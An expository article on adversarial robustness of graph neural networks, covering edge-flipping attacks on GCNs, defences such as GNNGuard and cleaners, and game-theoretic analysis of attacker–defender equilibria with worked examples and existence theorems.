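# Equilibrium between attacker and defender in adversarial graph robustness, and the ideal detector

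## Attacks on graph models, and the game-theoretic terms needed to discuss them

Adversarial graph robustness is the study of how models that learn from graphs behave when someone deliberately alters the graph. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as papers joined by citations or accounts joined by friendships. Small alterations can be enough to mislead a model. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fraudster who could evade a fraud detector by faking connections to several high-credit customers.

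The subject dates from 2018, when *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann) presented the first study of attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features. Attacks and defences then followed one another so quickly that *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graph* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) described an arms race. One conjecture is that the race ends at a point where neither side can improve. Stating that conjecture precisely requires terms from machine learning and game theory.

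### How a graph model classifies a node

In node classification, a model receives a graph, a list of features for every node, and labels for a few of the nodes, and it predicts the remaining labels. A common test case is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers. Each paper's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it, and its label is one of seven topics. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their model with only 20 labelled papers per topic.

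Their model, the graph convolutional network or GCN, is still the usual target of attacks. It is a graph neural network, meaning a neural network that computes a representation of each node by repeatedly combining it with those of its neighbours. One step of a GCN looks like this:

$$h'_u = \sigma\Big(W \sum_{v \in N(u)} \frac{h_v}{\sqrt{|N(u)|\,|N(v)|}}\Big)$$

Here $h_v$ is the current list of numbers for node $v$, which starts as the node's features, and $N(u)$ is the set containing $u$ and its neighbours. $W$ is a matrix of weights adjusted during training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The square-root term makes a neighbour count for more when it and $u$ both have few connections.

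A small example shows how one edge can flip a prediction. There are two topics, A and B, and the model takes a single step in which $W$ changes nothing, then predicts the topic with the higher score. The target paper $u$ has words that fit both topics equally, so its features are (1, 1). Its only neighbour, $a$, is clearly about A, with features (1, 0), and has seven neighbours. Each node also counts as its own neighbour, so $|N(u)|$ is 2 and $|N(a)|$ is 8. The target's own features therefore have weight 1/2, and those of $a$ have weight 1/4. The scores are 0.75 for A and 0.50 for B, so the model predicts A.

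Now an attacker adds an edge from $u$ to $v$, a B paper with features (0, 1) and one existing neighbour. Both $|N(u)|$ and $|N(v)|$ become 3. The target's own weight falls to 1/3, the weight of $a$ falls to about 0.20, and $v$ has weight 1/3. The scores are now 0.54 for A and 0.67 for B, so the prediction changes to B even though the target paper's text is unchanged.

The attack depends on the target having few neighbours. If $u$ had eight neighbours like $a$, the same edge would leave A ahead by 0.99 to 0.28. The attack also needs a $v$ with few neighbours, because a B paper with 25 would carry too little weight to flip the prediction. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, proved both tendencies for a simplified one-step GCN. Experiments support the one about targets. In the largest recent benchmark, by Ngo,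 Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, attacks on undefended models succeeded against only 5% to 28% of the best-connected nodes, while sparsely connected ones remained vulnerable.

### What the attacker may do

The perturbation budget is the largest number of edges, nodes or features the attacker may change. The example above used a budget of 1. Zügner and colleagues count every flipped feature and every added or removed edge, and cap the total at $\Delta$. They also separate the target node from the nodes the attacker controls, since an attacker can use hijacked accounts to change the prediction for an account they never touch.

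Even a budget of a small percentage of the graph's edges can allow many changes around a single node. On Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, a 5% budget allows 798 edge changes, while the average node has fewer than six neighbours. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a local budget, which caps the changes around each node.

Attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack changes the graph after training, when the model's weights are fixed. A poisoning attack changes it before or during training, so the attacker has to anticipate what the model will learn from the altered graph. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, write both as a single formula, where the two cases differ only in whether training uses the clean graph or the altered one.

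Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker can at most submit queries and look at the outputs. The important case for the arms race is the adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

### Why graphs are not like images

Much of the thinking about adversarial attacks comes from image classification, where an attacker can change a pixel slightly and follow the gradient, the direction in which the model's loss (its measure of error) rises fastest. An edge in a graph cannot change slightly because it is either present or absent. In *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) treated edges as partly present so that they could follow the gradient, then drew whole edges at random from the result.

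*EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradients can mislead an attack. The gradient sometimes predicts that flipping an edge will lower the loss when the flip actually raises it, and two flips that each lower the loss can raise it together. Its attack uses no gradients. It keeps a population of candidate lists of edges to flip, scores each by the model's accuracy after the flips, combines the best ones and mutates them at random. On average, this caused about 11% more accuracy loss than the best previous attack, so robustness figures from the older attacks were too high to that extent.

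Nodes also depend on one another, so one new edge affects the representations of many nodes at once, whereas altering one photograph doesn't change how a model classifies the next.

Attacks on graphs also require a definition of a noticeable change. Nobody can compare two graphs of several thousand nodes by eye, as they could two photographs, so researchers have used statistical tests instead, for instance on the degree distribution (how many nodes have one neighbour, how many have two, and so on). *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested four such measures on Cora. The attacker listed many harmful edges and used the ones that changed the measure least. This cut the noticeability scores by 64% to 100% and reduced the attack's effect by at most two percentage points. None of the four measures showed a statistically significant change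 until the added edges exceeded 10% of the original number.

Small changes can also alter a node's correct label. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) uses synthetic graphs, where the correct label can be computed after any change. In one setting, a budget of two more edges than the target node already had was enough to change the correct label of 99.4% of target nodes. A model that kept its original predictions for those nodes would be wrong, even if it appeared robust.

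### The defender's problem

Against evasion attacks on the edges, the defender wants weights that do well on the worst graph the attacker is allowed to produce. Gosch and colleagues write this as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{G' \in B(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\, y_i\big)$$

Here $G$ is the clean graph, $B(G)$ is the set of all graphs within the attacker's budget, and $G'$ is the graph the attacker picks from that set. The model $f_\theta$ has weights $\theta$, and $f_\theta(G')_i$ is its prediction for node $i$, whose true label is $y_i$. The loss $\ell$ is large when the prediction is bad, and the sum runs over the $m$ labelled nodes. In the inner problem, the attacker finds the permitted graph with the highest total loss, and in the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that make this highest loss as low as possible.

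Adversarial training tries to solve this problem in practice by repeatedly choosing perturbations that raise the model's current loss, then training on them to update the weights. The attack step is always approximate. According to Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, finding the worst change exactly is intractable even when the attacker alters only features. They instead solve a simpler problem that drops the non-linear function and allows fractional changes, which gives an explicit formula for the worst perturbation. Each node gets a share of the perturbation proportional to the square root of its degree (its number of neighbours, here plus one), and every node's features move along the same line, which depends only on the weights.

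The min-max problem also has a trivial solution when the test nodes are already in the training graph. The defender can store the clean graph and use it in place of any graph that arrives later. Gosch and colleagues prove that this gives perfect robustness without reducing accuracy. But it is useless once a new node appears, so a meaningful test needs nodes that the model has not seen.

### Robust classifiers, cleaners and detectors

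The min-max problem describes a robust classifier, which must still give the right label on an altered graph. GNNGuard is a well-known robust classifier that at each step filters out edges between nodes whose representations are too different.

A cleaner edits the graph before passing it to a classifier. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes that share too few features. SVD-GCN replaces the table of connections with a simplified approximation, which is intended to remove the attacker's edges as noise. A cleaner can also do damage by deleting genuine edges.

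A detector flags a graph, node or edge as adversarially changed. It doesn't have to repair anything or predict the right label, and a good one rarely misses an attack or raises a false alarm. *EDoG* (2022) describes a detector for edges that uses a model trained on many small samples of the graph. If the attacker has added very few edges, each sample will probably contain none of them, so the model learns what normal edges look like. The detector in *Detecting Topology Attacks against Graph Neural Networks* (2022) flags the victim nodes instead.

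These roles can overlap. Jo and colleagues trained a model to score each edge by how likely it is to be an attack. It outperformed eleven other methods at detection in 23 of 28 comparisons. It also worked as a cleaner, since deleting the suspicious edges improved the accuracy of the classifier run afterward.

### How attack and defence stand

Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks. They attacked nodes that the model had classified correctly, deliberately mixing well-connected and poorly connected ones, so their percentages do not describe the whole graph. The table gives results on Cora for a budget of one edge, and each range runs from the weakest attack to the strongest.

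| Target nodes misclassified | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| GCN without defence | 13–32% | 15–33% |
| GNNGuard | 6–8% | 7–10% |

The low end for the undefended GCN comes from a crude baseline that picks edges without using any model. GNNGuard performs worse on graphs where neighbours tend to have different labels. On one such graph, Chameleon, it deleted every edge and had zero misclassifications only because no edges were left to attack.

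These numbers are encouraging for the defender, but Ngo and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which are built to get around a particular defence. For example, if a defence filters out edges between dissimilar nodes, the attacker can restrict the search to edges that pass the filter. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) categorised 49 published defences, chose seven, including GNNGuard, and wrote an adaptive attack for each. Against these attacks, most of the seven were no better, or only marginally better, than a GCN with no defence. SVD-GCN's accuracy fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in another.

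*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that many attacks assume the attacker can change any edge, which a real attacker may not be able to do.

### Terms from game theory

A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each that depends on all the players' choices. Here the players are the attacker, whose strategies are the graphs within the budget, and the defender, whose strategies are the possible weights, cleaning rules or detection rules.

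A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. An attacker's best reply to the weights $\theta$ achieves the inner maximum in the defender's problem, and an adaptive attack is an attempt to find one. An attack that ignores the defence is generally not a best reply, so surviving it is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

A pure strategy is a single choice, and a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over such choices. Suppose an attacker can succeed by adding either of two fake edges, and an auditor has time to check only one. If the auditor always checks the same edge, an attacker who knows this adds the other and always succeeds. The attacker succeeds only half the time, whichever edge they add, if the auditor tosses a coin to decide which one to check.

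In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss. The min-max problem is zero-sum because the attacker tries to increase the same loss function that the defender tries to decrease. In practice, their objectives aren't always exact opposites. The attack of Akhondzadeh and colleagues targets accuracy directly, while models normally train on a smoother substitute. When the defender uses a detector, a false alarm hurts the defender but may not benefit the attacker.

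The min-max problem also sets the order of moves, with the defender committing to weights before the attacker replies. A Stackelberg equilibrium is based on this order, whereas a Nash equilibrium requires each side's strategy to be a best reply to the other's.

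## What kind of balance the conjecture could mean

In *Attacking and Securing Community Detection*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pose the conjecture for graphs as a question. They study an attacker and a defender who both edit the same network, and ask, "Does it eventually reach an equilibrium state?" Their setting is narrower than the arms race as a whole because it covers only community detection, which means dividing a network into densely connected groups. The attacker wants certain nodes, such as the members of a money-laundering ring, to end up in different groups.

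Niu and colleagues write in their abstract that both players update their strategies until they reach a Nash equilibrium. But the game they define is a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker moves first, and they prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists. The two kinds of equilibrium can imply very different amounts of damage.

Researchers asked this question about machine learning before they asked it about graphs. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, first published in 2018, listed "whether the game stabilizes eventually" among the issues that a game model of machine learning must address. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, asked under what conditions nobody can propose a better attack or defence, and found such conditions for a simple kind of two-class classifier.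 Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, modelled fake product reviews as a game between spammers and detectors. They reported that their algorithm reliably finds an "equilibrial detector", which keeps spammers from their goal whatever mixture of strategies they use.

All of this concerns games with fixed rules. As for the arms race itself, Zhou and colleagues remark that in many security applications it seems never-ending. To conclude that the race will come to rest, one would need an argument like this:

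1. The attacker and the defender each have a fixed set of options.
2. Each keeps switching to an option that does better against the opponent's current one.
3. This process comes to a stop.

If all three premises are true, the stopping point is an equilibrium, because otherwise one side would switch again.

### Are the options fixed?

For a given graph and budget, the attacker has a fixed but very large set of options. Cora's 2,708 papers form about 3.7 million pairs, and an attacker can add or remove an edge between any pair. There are about 6.7 trillion ways to make two changes.

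New edge attacks still appear, such as the spectral edge attacks of *SEA* (2025), but a new attack method doesn't necessarily give the attacker new options. The evolutionary attack EvA did more damage than earlier attacks by finding better combinations of edges to flip, which had been available to every earlier attacker with the same budget.

Other attacks do give the attacker new options, such as adding whole nodes to the graph. *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018) reports that this cut a GCN's accuracy to 3%. Li, Di and colleagues point out in *Fight Fire with Fire* that open platforms make such attacks possible, and that the defences against them rely on assumptions about the attack pattern. An equilibrium between edge attacks and edge defences need not hold once the attacker can add nodes.

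The premise holds if the rules list every permitted change at the start, including new nodes, but the conclusion then applies only to players who follow those rules. In Pal and Vidal's game, for example, each side may add only a limited perturbation to the input, and the defender's perturbation can't depend on which input arrives. Their equilibrium therefore doesn't rule out a better defence that retrains the classifier.

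### Does each side keep improving?

The second premise fits players in a game better than it fits researchers. Mujkanovic and colleagues used adaptive attacks to show that most of the defences they tested had looked strong only because earlier attacks were poor responses to them.

Published results that look like an equilibrium, where no better attack or defence exists among the permitted options, may instead reflect a stalemate, where nobody currently knows a better one. Further effort can end a stalemate. The two are difficult to tell apart on graphs because finding the worst permitted change is usually intractable.

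### Does the process stop?

A small game shows why the third premise can fail even when the first two are true. The attacker can add one of two kinds of fake edge. A strong edge does 6 units of damage, and a camouflaged edge, chosen to look ordinary, does 4. The defender can inspect only one kind, and an inspected edge does no damage.

| Damage | Defender inspects strong edges | Defender inspects camouflaged edges |
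|---|---|---|
| Attacker adds a strong edge | 0 | 6 |
| Attacker adds a camouflaged edge | 4 | 0 |

Suppose the attacker adds a strong edge while the defender is inspecting camouflaged ones. The damage is 6, so the defender switches to inspecting strong edges, which cuts it to 0. The attacker then switches to a camouflaged edge, which raises it to 4. The defender goes back to inspecting camouflaged edges, the damage falls to 0 again, and the attacker returns to the strong edge. Both players are now back where they began, and every switch helped the player who made it.

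If a single player has finitely many options and every move improves the same number, the player must eventually stop because no option can come up twice. This reasoning fails with two opponents because each undoes the other's progress, so the same options can come up again. Neural networks trained against each other can cycle in a similar way.

The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of single choices that are best replies to each other. If $L(a, d)$ is the damage when the attacker chooses $a$ and the defender chooses $d$, a pure Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is a pair $(a^*, d^*)$ with

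$$L(a, d^*) \;\le\; L(a^*, d^*) \;\le\; L(a^*, d) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and every } d.$$

The left-hand inequality means that the attacker cannot raise the damage by switching, and the right-hand one means that the defender cannot lower it by switching. Each of the four cells in the table violates one of these inequalities.

### The equilibrium in mixed strategies

A mixed Nash equilibrium satisfies the same two inequalities, with probability distributions instead of single choices and expected damage instead of damage. The two-edge game has exactly one mixed Nash equilibrium.

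Let the attacker add a strong edge with probability $p$. If the defender inspects strong edges, only camouflaged ones get through, and the expected damage is $4(1-p)$. If the defender inspects camouflaged edges, it is $6p$. The defender will pick whichever is smaller, so the attacker does best by making them equal:

$$4(1-p) = 6p, \qquad p = 0.4.$$

Either way, the expected damage is 2.4. If the defender inspects strong edges with probability $q$, a strong edge does $6(1-q)$ damage on average and a camouflaged edge does $4q$. Both equal 2.4 when $q = 0.6$.

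The value of the game is an expected damage of 2.4. The attacker can guarantee at least that much whatever the defender does, and the defender can limit it to at most that much whatever the attacker does. The attacker uses the more damaging edge less than half the time because the defender looks for it more often.

So an equilibrium exists, but the players in the cycle never reach it because they always make single choices. The damage repeats the sequence 6, 0, 4, 0 for as long as they continue.

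Defenders who cannot watch everything at once face the same problem in larger games. In *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (2017), one player places detectors on a network and the other chooses which parts to attack. When there are too few detectors to cover the whole network, both players have to randomise in equilibrium. *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* (2022) cites an earlier study with a similar result for classifiers. That study found no pure Nash equilibrium in its game, but mixed strategies made the classifiers more robust.

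The two-edge game also shows what happens when the options grow. Suppose the attacker learns to inject a fake node that does 5 units of damage and that neither edge inspection can catch. The attacker will now always inject the node, and the damage rises from 2.4 to 5. If the defender then develops a node inspection, but still has time for only one of the three inspections, the new equilibrium has a value of

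$$\frac{2}{\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 3.24.$$

The players have an equilibrium again, but it is a worse one for the defender than before.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from a Nash equilibrium by adding up what each player could gain by switching to a best reply. If both players in the two-edge game toss a fair coin, the expected damage is 2.5. The attacker could raise it to 3 by always adding a strong edge, and the defender could lower it to 2 by always inspecting strong edges, so the exploitability is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. On a real graph, researchers can usually compute only the gains from the replies they know how to find, so they may underestimate exploitability and mistake a stalemate for an equilibrium.

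### Who moves first

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player sees the other's choice before making their own. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other sees the commitment and replies. When the defender leads in a zero-sum game, the Stackelberg equilibrium has the defender choose $d$ to minimise

$$\max_{a} L(a, d),$$

which is the form of the defender's min-max problem in adversarial training.

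In the two-edge game, suppose the leader must make a single visible choice. If the attacker leads, the defender inspects whichever edge the attacker added, and the damage is 0. If the defender leads, its best choice is to inspect strong edges. The attacker then adds a camouflaged edge, and the damage is 4. Moving first is a disadvantage for both players because it reveals their choice to the other.

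That disadvantage disappears if the leader can commit to probabilities and keep the draw secret. A defender who announces a 60% chance of inspecting strong edges, and draws only after the attacker has chosen, still limits the expected damage to 2.4. An attacker who announces $p = 0.4$ and hides which edge came up can still secure an expected damage of 2.4. A random defence is much less useful if the defender draws once, deploys the result and leaves it in place for attackers to study.

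The outcome with a visible pure commitment also shows why a Stackelberg equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. When the defender inspects strong edges and the attacker has added a camouflaged one, the defender would gain by switching, but the rules don't allow a second move. Niu and colleagues informally describe their Stackelberg equilibrium as a point where neither player can benefit from changing, given the other's decision. That description fits a Nash equilibrium, but their formal definition requires the leader's choice to be the best one given how the follower will reply to each option.

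A defence at a Stackelberg equilibrium can still be weak. In *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy*, the equilibrium network has the highest accuracy under attack among all networks with the same structure, but that accuracy could be low.

The timing of an attack usually determines who moves first. In an evasion attack, the defender does, because the model's weights are fixed before the attack. In Zhou and colleagues' example, an email provider has to release its spam filter, and spammers can then send it test messages to learn what it lets through.

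In a poisoning attack, the attacker moves before training. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, write this as two nested optimisation problems. The attacker picks the altered graph in the outer problem, and a graph neural network trains on it in the inner problem.

Poisoning is not comparable to the case where the attacker leads and the damage is 0, because in that case the defender knows which kind of edge the attacker has added. In poisoning, the defender sees the altered graph but not which edges are fake, and ordinary training does not identify them. It lowers the loss on the altered graph, even if that means learning from the attacker's edges.

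In poisoning, the defender often chooses a training method before the attacker picks a graph. The defender may have decided to train GNNGuard instead of a plain GCN, for example, and an attacker who knows this can choose the poisoned graph accordingly. Training on that graph then produces the weights. The defender therefore moves first if "the defence" means the method, and last if it means the weights.

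### When attacks and false alarms have costs

Real attackers and defenders face burdens that a zero-sum game doesn't include. *A Survey of Adversarial Learning on Graphs* (2020) notes that removing an edge usually takes the attacker more resources than adding one, and defenders have to deal with false alarms.

*Adversarial Classification on Social Networks* (2018) includes a cost of this second kind. The defender sets up detectors at the nodes of a social network, and an attacker who knows how they work chooses what malicious content to post and where. The attacker wants that content to spread. The defender wants to stop it while letting harmless content spread, so a detector that blocks everything is a bad choice.

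A false-alarm cost changes the two-edge game in a way that may be surprising. Suppose that inspecting camouflaged edges always leads the defender to delete some genuine edges too, which costs the defender 1 and brings the attacker nothing. The defender is now indifferent between the two inspections when

$$4(1-p) = 6p + 1, \qquad p = 0.3.$$

In the new Nash equilibrium, the attacker adds strong edges less often than before. The defender's probabilities stay the same, at 0.6 and 0.4, because they depend on the attacker's payoffs, which haven't changed. The attacker still gains 2.4 on average, but the defender loses 2.8 (2.4 in damage and 0.4 in false alarms), so no single number now describes the outcome for both.

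The order of moves also matters, even when the leader commits to probabilities. Suppose the attacker publicly commits to $p = 0.31$. The defender then loses 2.76 on average by inspecting strong edges and 2.86 by inspecting camouflaged edges, so it always inspects strong edges. The attacker uses the defender's dislike of false alarms to steer the inspections, and gains 2.76 instead of the 2.4 it would get at the Nash equilibrium.

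At exactly $p = 0.3$, the defender does equally well with either inspection, but the attacker gains 2.8 or 1.8 depending on which one the defender picks. Definitions of a Stackelberg equilibrium therefore need a rule for ties. *Adversarial Classification on Social Networks* assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. Niu and colleagues assume that the follower picks the tied reply that is worst for the leader.

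Costs can also stop attacks. If adding either kind of edge cost the attacker 5 and the defender inspected strong edges, a camouflaged edge would give the attacker 4 − 5 = −1 and a strong edge would give −5, so the attacker would do best not to attack. The defender would have no reason to change either, so this is a pure Nash equilibrium, which the same game lacked without the cost.

Zhou and colleagues describe an equilibrium from earlier work by Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton that depends on trade-offs for both sides. The defender could catch more malicious items, but the extra false alarms would outweigh the benefit, while any further items the attacker disguised would become less useful to the attacker. This is probably closer to what people imagine as a balance between attack and defence, and a purely zero-sum model of damage leaves out these trade-offs.

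Ignoring what the attacker gives up by attacking can also lead to a worse defence. Zhou and colleagues found in experiments with support vector machine classifiers that training against unrestricted attacks reduced accuracy when the real attacks were mild. Training against attackers who avoid spoiling their own malicious content worked well however severe the attacks were.

### Local equilibrium

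A local equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by making a small change to their own. The inequalities that define a Nash equilibrium have to hold only for strategies close to the current ones, so a player may still have a much better strategy further away.

Two sets of model weights are close if their values differ slightly, but closeness between graphs has to be defined, for example as differing by one edge. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that two edge flips can increase the damage together even when each reduces it alone, so an attacker who tries only single flips can stop at a local optimum and miss a better attack.

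The difference matters for the algorithm of Niu and colleagues. Each player keeps a list of scores for possible edge changes and adjusts the scores by following a gradient. To predict the defender's response, the attacker's update rule assumes that the defender's gradient is zero. The gradient is zero at the defender's best reply, but it can also be zero at a local optimum that is far from the best. The pseudocode runs for a preset number of rounds, so stopping isn't evidence of an equilibrium either. The paper refers to a Nash equilibrium in its abstract and a Stackelberg equilibrium in its theorem, but its algorithm can at most be expected to find a local one.

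### A stable point without an opponent

*Adverseness vs. Equilibrium* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *TopFeaRe*, a defence by the same group (USENIX Security conference, 2026), use "equilibrium" as it is used in the study of dynamical systems, not in game theory. A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change over time according to fixed equations. An equilibrium point is a state in which the quantities stop changing. It is asymptotically stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, like a marble settling back at the bottom of a bowl.

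TopFeaRe condenses a whole graph into two numbers, $r$ for its connections and $q$ for its features. In the simplest version, they change as follows:

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -Mr + \frac{\gamma_r\, q}{1+\gamma_r\, q}, \qquad \frac{dq}{dt} = -Cq + \frac{\gamma_q\, r}{1+\gamma_q\, r}$$

$M$ is an average based on the nodes' degrees, and $C$ is an average of how much neighbours' features differ. The coefficients $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_q$ measure connection strength and also depend on degrees and feature differences. Fan and colleagues interpret a higher $r$ as greater resistance to attack.

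As an illustration, let $M = C = 1$ and $\gamma_r = \gamma_q = 4$. Both rates of change are zero when $r = q = 0.75$. If a disturbance pushes both numbers down to 0.5, they rise at a rate of about 0.17, and if it pushes them up to 1, they fall at a rate of 0.2. The point is stable. (The general formula that Fan and colleagues print for this point seems to contain a sign error, since it makes $q$ negative whenever the coefficients are positive.)

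The practical method is a cleaner that scores every edge by how similar its two ends are, combining the overlap of their neighbourhoods with the similarity of their features. It deletes edges starting with the least similar, and restores an edge if deleting it raised neither measure of connection strength. Fan and colleagues tested it against four existing attacks. On Cora-ML, with a perturbation rate of 25%, it outperformed the second-best cleaning method by 1.8% to 16.4%, depending on which of three attacks they used.

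These results may make TopFeaRe a useful cleaner, but the attacker is not a player in its equilibrium. The equations treat an attack as an oscillation of the system and give the attacker no options to choose from and no payoff to increase.

Treating an attack as a disturbance is also a problem because the attack can move the stable point itself. Stability means that $r$ and $q$ return to the same point as long as the coefficients stay the same, but adding edges changes the degrees and feature differences, and therefore the coefficients. If an attack lowered both $\gamma_r$ and $\gamma_q$ from 4 to 2 in the example above, the stable point would move from 0.75 to 0.5, and the system would have no tendency to return to 0.75. In measurements by Fan and colleagues on Cora-ML, $r$ and $q$ fell as the perturbation rate rose from 3% to 30%, which is consistent with this explanation.

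A stable point of this kind could be part of a game-theoretic equilibrium, but that would need a separate proof. The proof would have to show that no permitted change to the graph does more harm after cleaning than the current attack, and that no other cleaning rule works better against that attack.

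## When an equilibrium can be proved to exist

One short equation gives the equilibrium of the two-edge game. Nobody can solve the corresponding problem for a neural network on a real graph, but proving that an equilibrium exists is much easier than finding one. Four general theorems give sufficient conditions for existence, and most games with a fixed budget of edge changes meet the conditions of at least one theorem.

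### Four existence theorems

| Theorem | Each player's options | Payoffs | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann (1928) | Finitely many | Zero-sum | A mixed equilibrium |
| Nash (1950) | Finitely many | Any | A mixed equilibrium |
| Glicksberg (1952) | A compact set | Continuous | A mixed equilibrium |
| Sion (1958) | Convex sets, both compact | Zero-sum, concave in the attacker's choice and convex in the defender's, with mild continuity | A pure equilibrium |

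Suppose the attacker uses option $i$ with probability $p_i$, the defender uses option $j$ with probability $q_j$, and the damage is $L(i,j)$. Von Neumann proved that

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{q}\sum_{i,j} p_i\,q_j\,L(i,j) \;=\; \min_{q}\,\max_{p}\sum_{i,j} p_i\,q_j\,L(i,j).$$

The left side is the most expected damage the attacker can guarantee after announcing its probabilities. The right side is the lowest expected damage the defender can guarantee after announcing its own. The left side can't exceed the right, because announcing first never helps. Von Neumann proved that the two sides are equal, and their common value is called the value of the game. Nash's theorem doesn't require one player's gain to be the other's loss, so it also covers games that penalize false alarms.

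A network's weights are real numbers, so the defender has infinitely many options and the last two theorems become relevant. The set of allowed weights is compact if it is closed and bounded, for example if every weight must lie between −10 and 10 inclusive. It is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The loss is convex in the weights if averaging two choices of weights never gives a higher loss than the average of their two losses. Under Sion's conditions, neither player needs to randomise. (His theorem needs only one of the two players' sets to be compact to show that the game has a value, and it allows a slightly weaker condition than convexity of the loss.) Glicksberg's theorem doesn't require convexity, but the equilibrium may be mixed.

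Infinite games can lack even a value when these conditions fail. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. However one player randomizes, the other can name a number large enough to win almost every time. Neither player can therefore guarantee any positive chance of winning or drawing, even though the only payoffs are win, lose or draw.

### Applying the theorems to a budget of edge changes

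Take an evasion attack on the edges of a fixed graph. The existence proof has four steps.

1. The attacker has finitely many options, such as the roughly 3.7 million single-edge changes on Cora.
2. The defender chooses weights from a compact set, for example by keeping each weight within a fixed range.
3. For each of the attacker's graphs, the loss is a continuous function of the weights. A GCN consists of sums, products and simple continuous functions, and the usual training loss is continuous too.
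4. Glicksberg's theorem therefore gives a mixed equilibrium.

The proof does not require the loss to be convex, so it covers neural networks of any depth. Glicksberg's theorem is not even necessary, because a computer stores each weight with limited precision. A small two-layer GCN for Cora has 23,040 weights, so at 32 bits each, the defender has at most $2^{737{,}280}$ models to choose from. Since this number is finite, von Neumann's theorem applies.

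The number of misclassified nodes, called the 0-1 loss, is not continuous, because it jumps whenever a prediction flips. The game still has a value, and the proof needs only that the loss is bounded and that the attacker has finitely many graphs $G_1, \dots, G_N$. For any weights $\theta$, list the losses

$$\big(L(G_1,\theta),\, L(G_2,\theta),\, \dots,\, L(G_N,\theta)\big)$$

and treat the list as a point in $N$-dimensional space. By randomising over models, the defender can reach any weighted average of such points. The attacker's best reply picks the largest coordinate. Let $v$ be the lowest level to which the defender can bring that largest coordinate, or which it can at least approach.

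No reachable point has all its coordinates below $v$. The reachable points form a convex set, and so do the points whose coordinates are all below $v$. Since the two sets don't overlap, a flat surface separates them. The tilt of this surface gives the attacker a probability $p_i$ for each graph such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\, L(G_i,\theta) \;\ge\; v \quad\text{for every } \theta.$$

The attacker can therefore secure $v$, and the defender can hold the loss to $v$ or as close to it as it likes.

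An exact equilibrium also exists for the 0-1 loss on a fixed set of nodes. With $m$ nodes, every entry in the list is a whole number from 0 to $m$, so only finitely many lists are possible, and the game is equivalent to a finite one. With other bounded losses, the defender may only be able to approach $v$. For example, if the loss is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label and the weights have no limit, increasing the weights may push the loss towards zero without reaching it.

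The same proof works for poisoning once a defender's pure strategy is redefined as a rule that assigns weights to each graph the defender might receive. The set of these rules is still compact because there are finitely many such graphs.

### What existence leaves open

The equilibrium is generally a mixture of models, and the defender can't replace the mixture with a single model by averaging the weights. Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta$, and its loss is $(\theta^2-1)^2$. The weights −1 and 1 both have a loss of 0, but their average, 0, has a loss of 1. If the loss is convex in the weights, the averaged model does at least as well as the mixture against every attack.

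The continuous game still has a most robust single model, the one with the lowest worst-case loss. But that loss can be higher than the value of the game, as in the two-edge game, where the loss is 4 and the value is 2.4. The model also need not form an equilibrium with any attack.

The proof also does not give a practical way to find the mixture. If the loss is continuous and the weights are bounded, a standard result on convex sets shows that the defender needs to mix at most $N$ models, where $N$ is the number of graphs the attacker can produce. With two edge changes on Cora, $N$ is several trillion.

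A proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't show whether the system is safe, because the value of the game can be high or low. If a model classifies every node correctly on every permitted graph, it forms a pure equilibrium with any attack, and the value of the 0-1 game is zero. An equilibrium also exists if the attacker can fool every possible model on every node.

### A game without a pure equilibrium

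Most equilibrium proofs in adversarial machine learning concern inputs such as images, which an attacker can change by small continuous amounts. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) studied two-class classification in which the attacker can move each input by a limited distance. They assumed both classes can occur everywhere in the input space.

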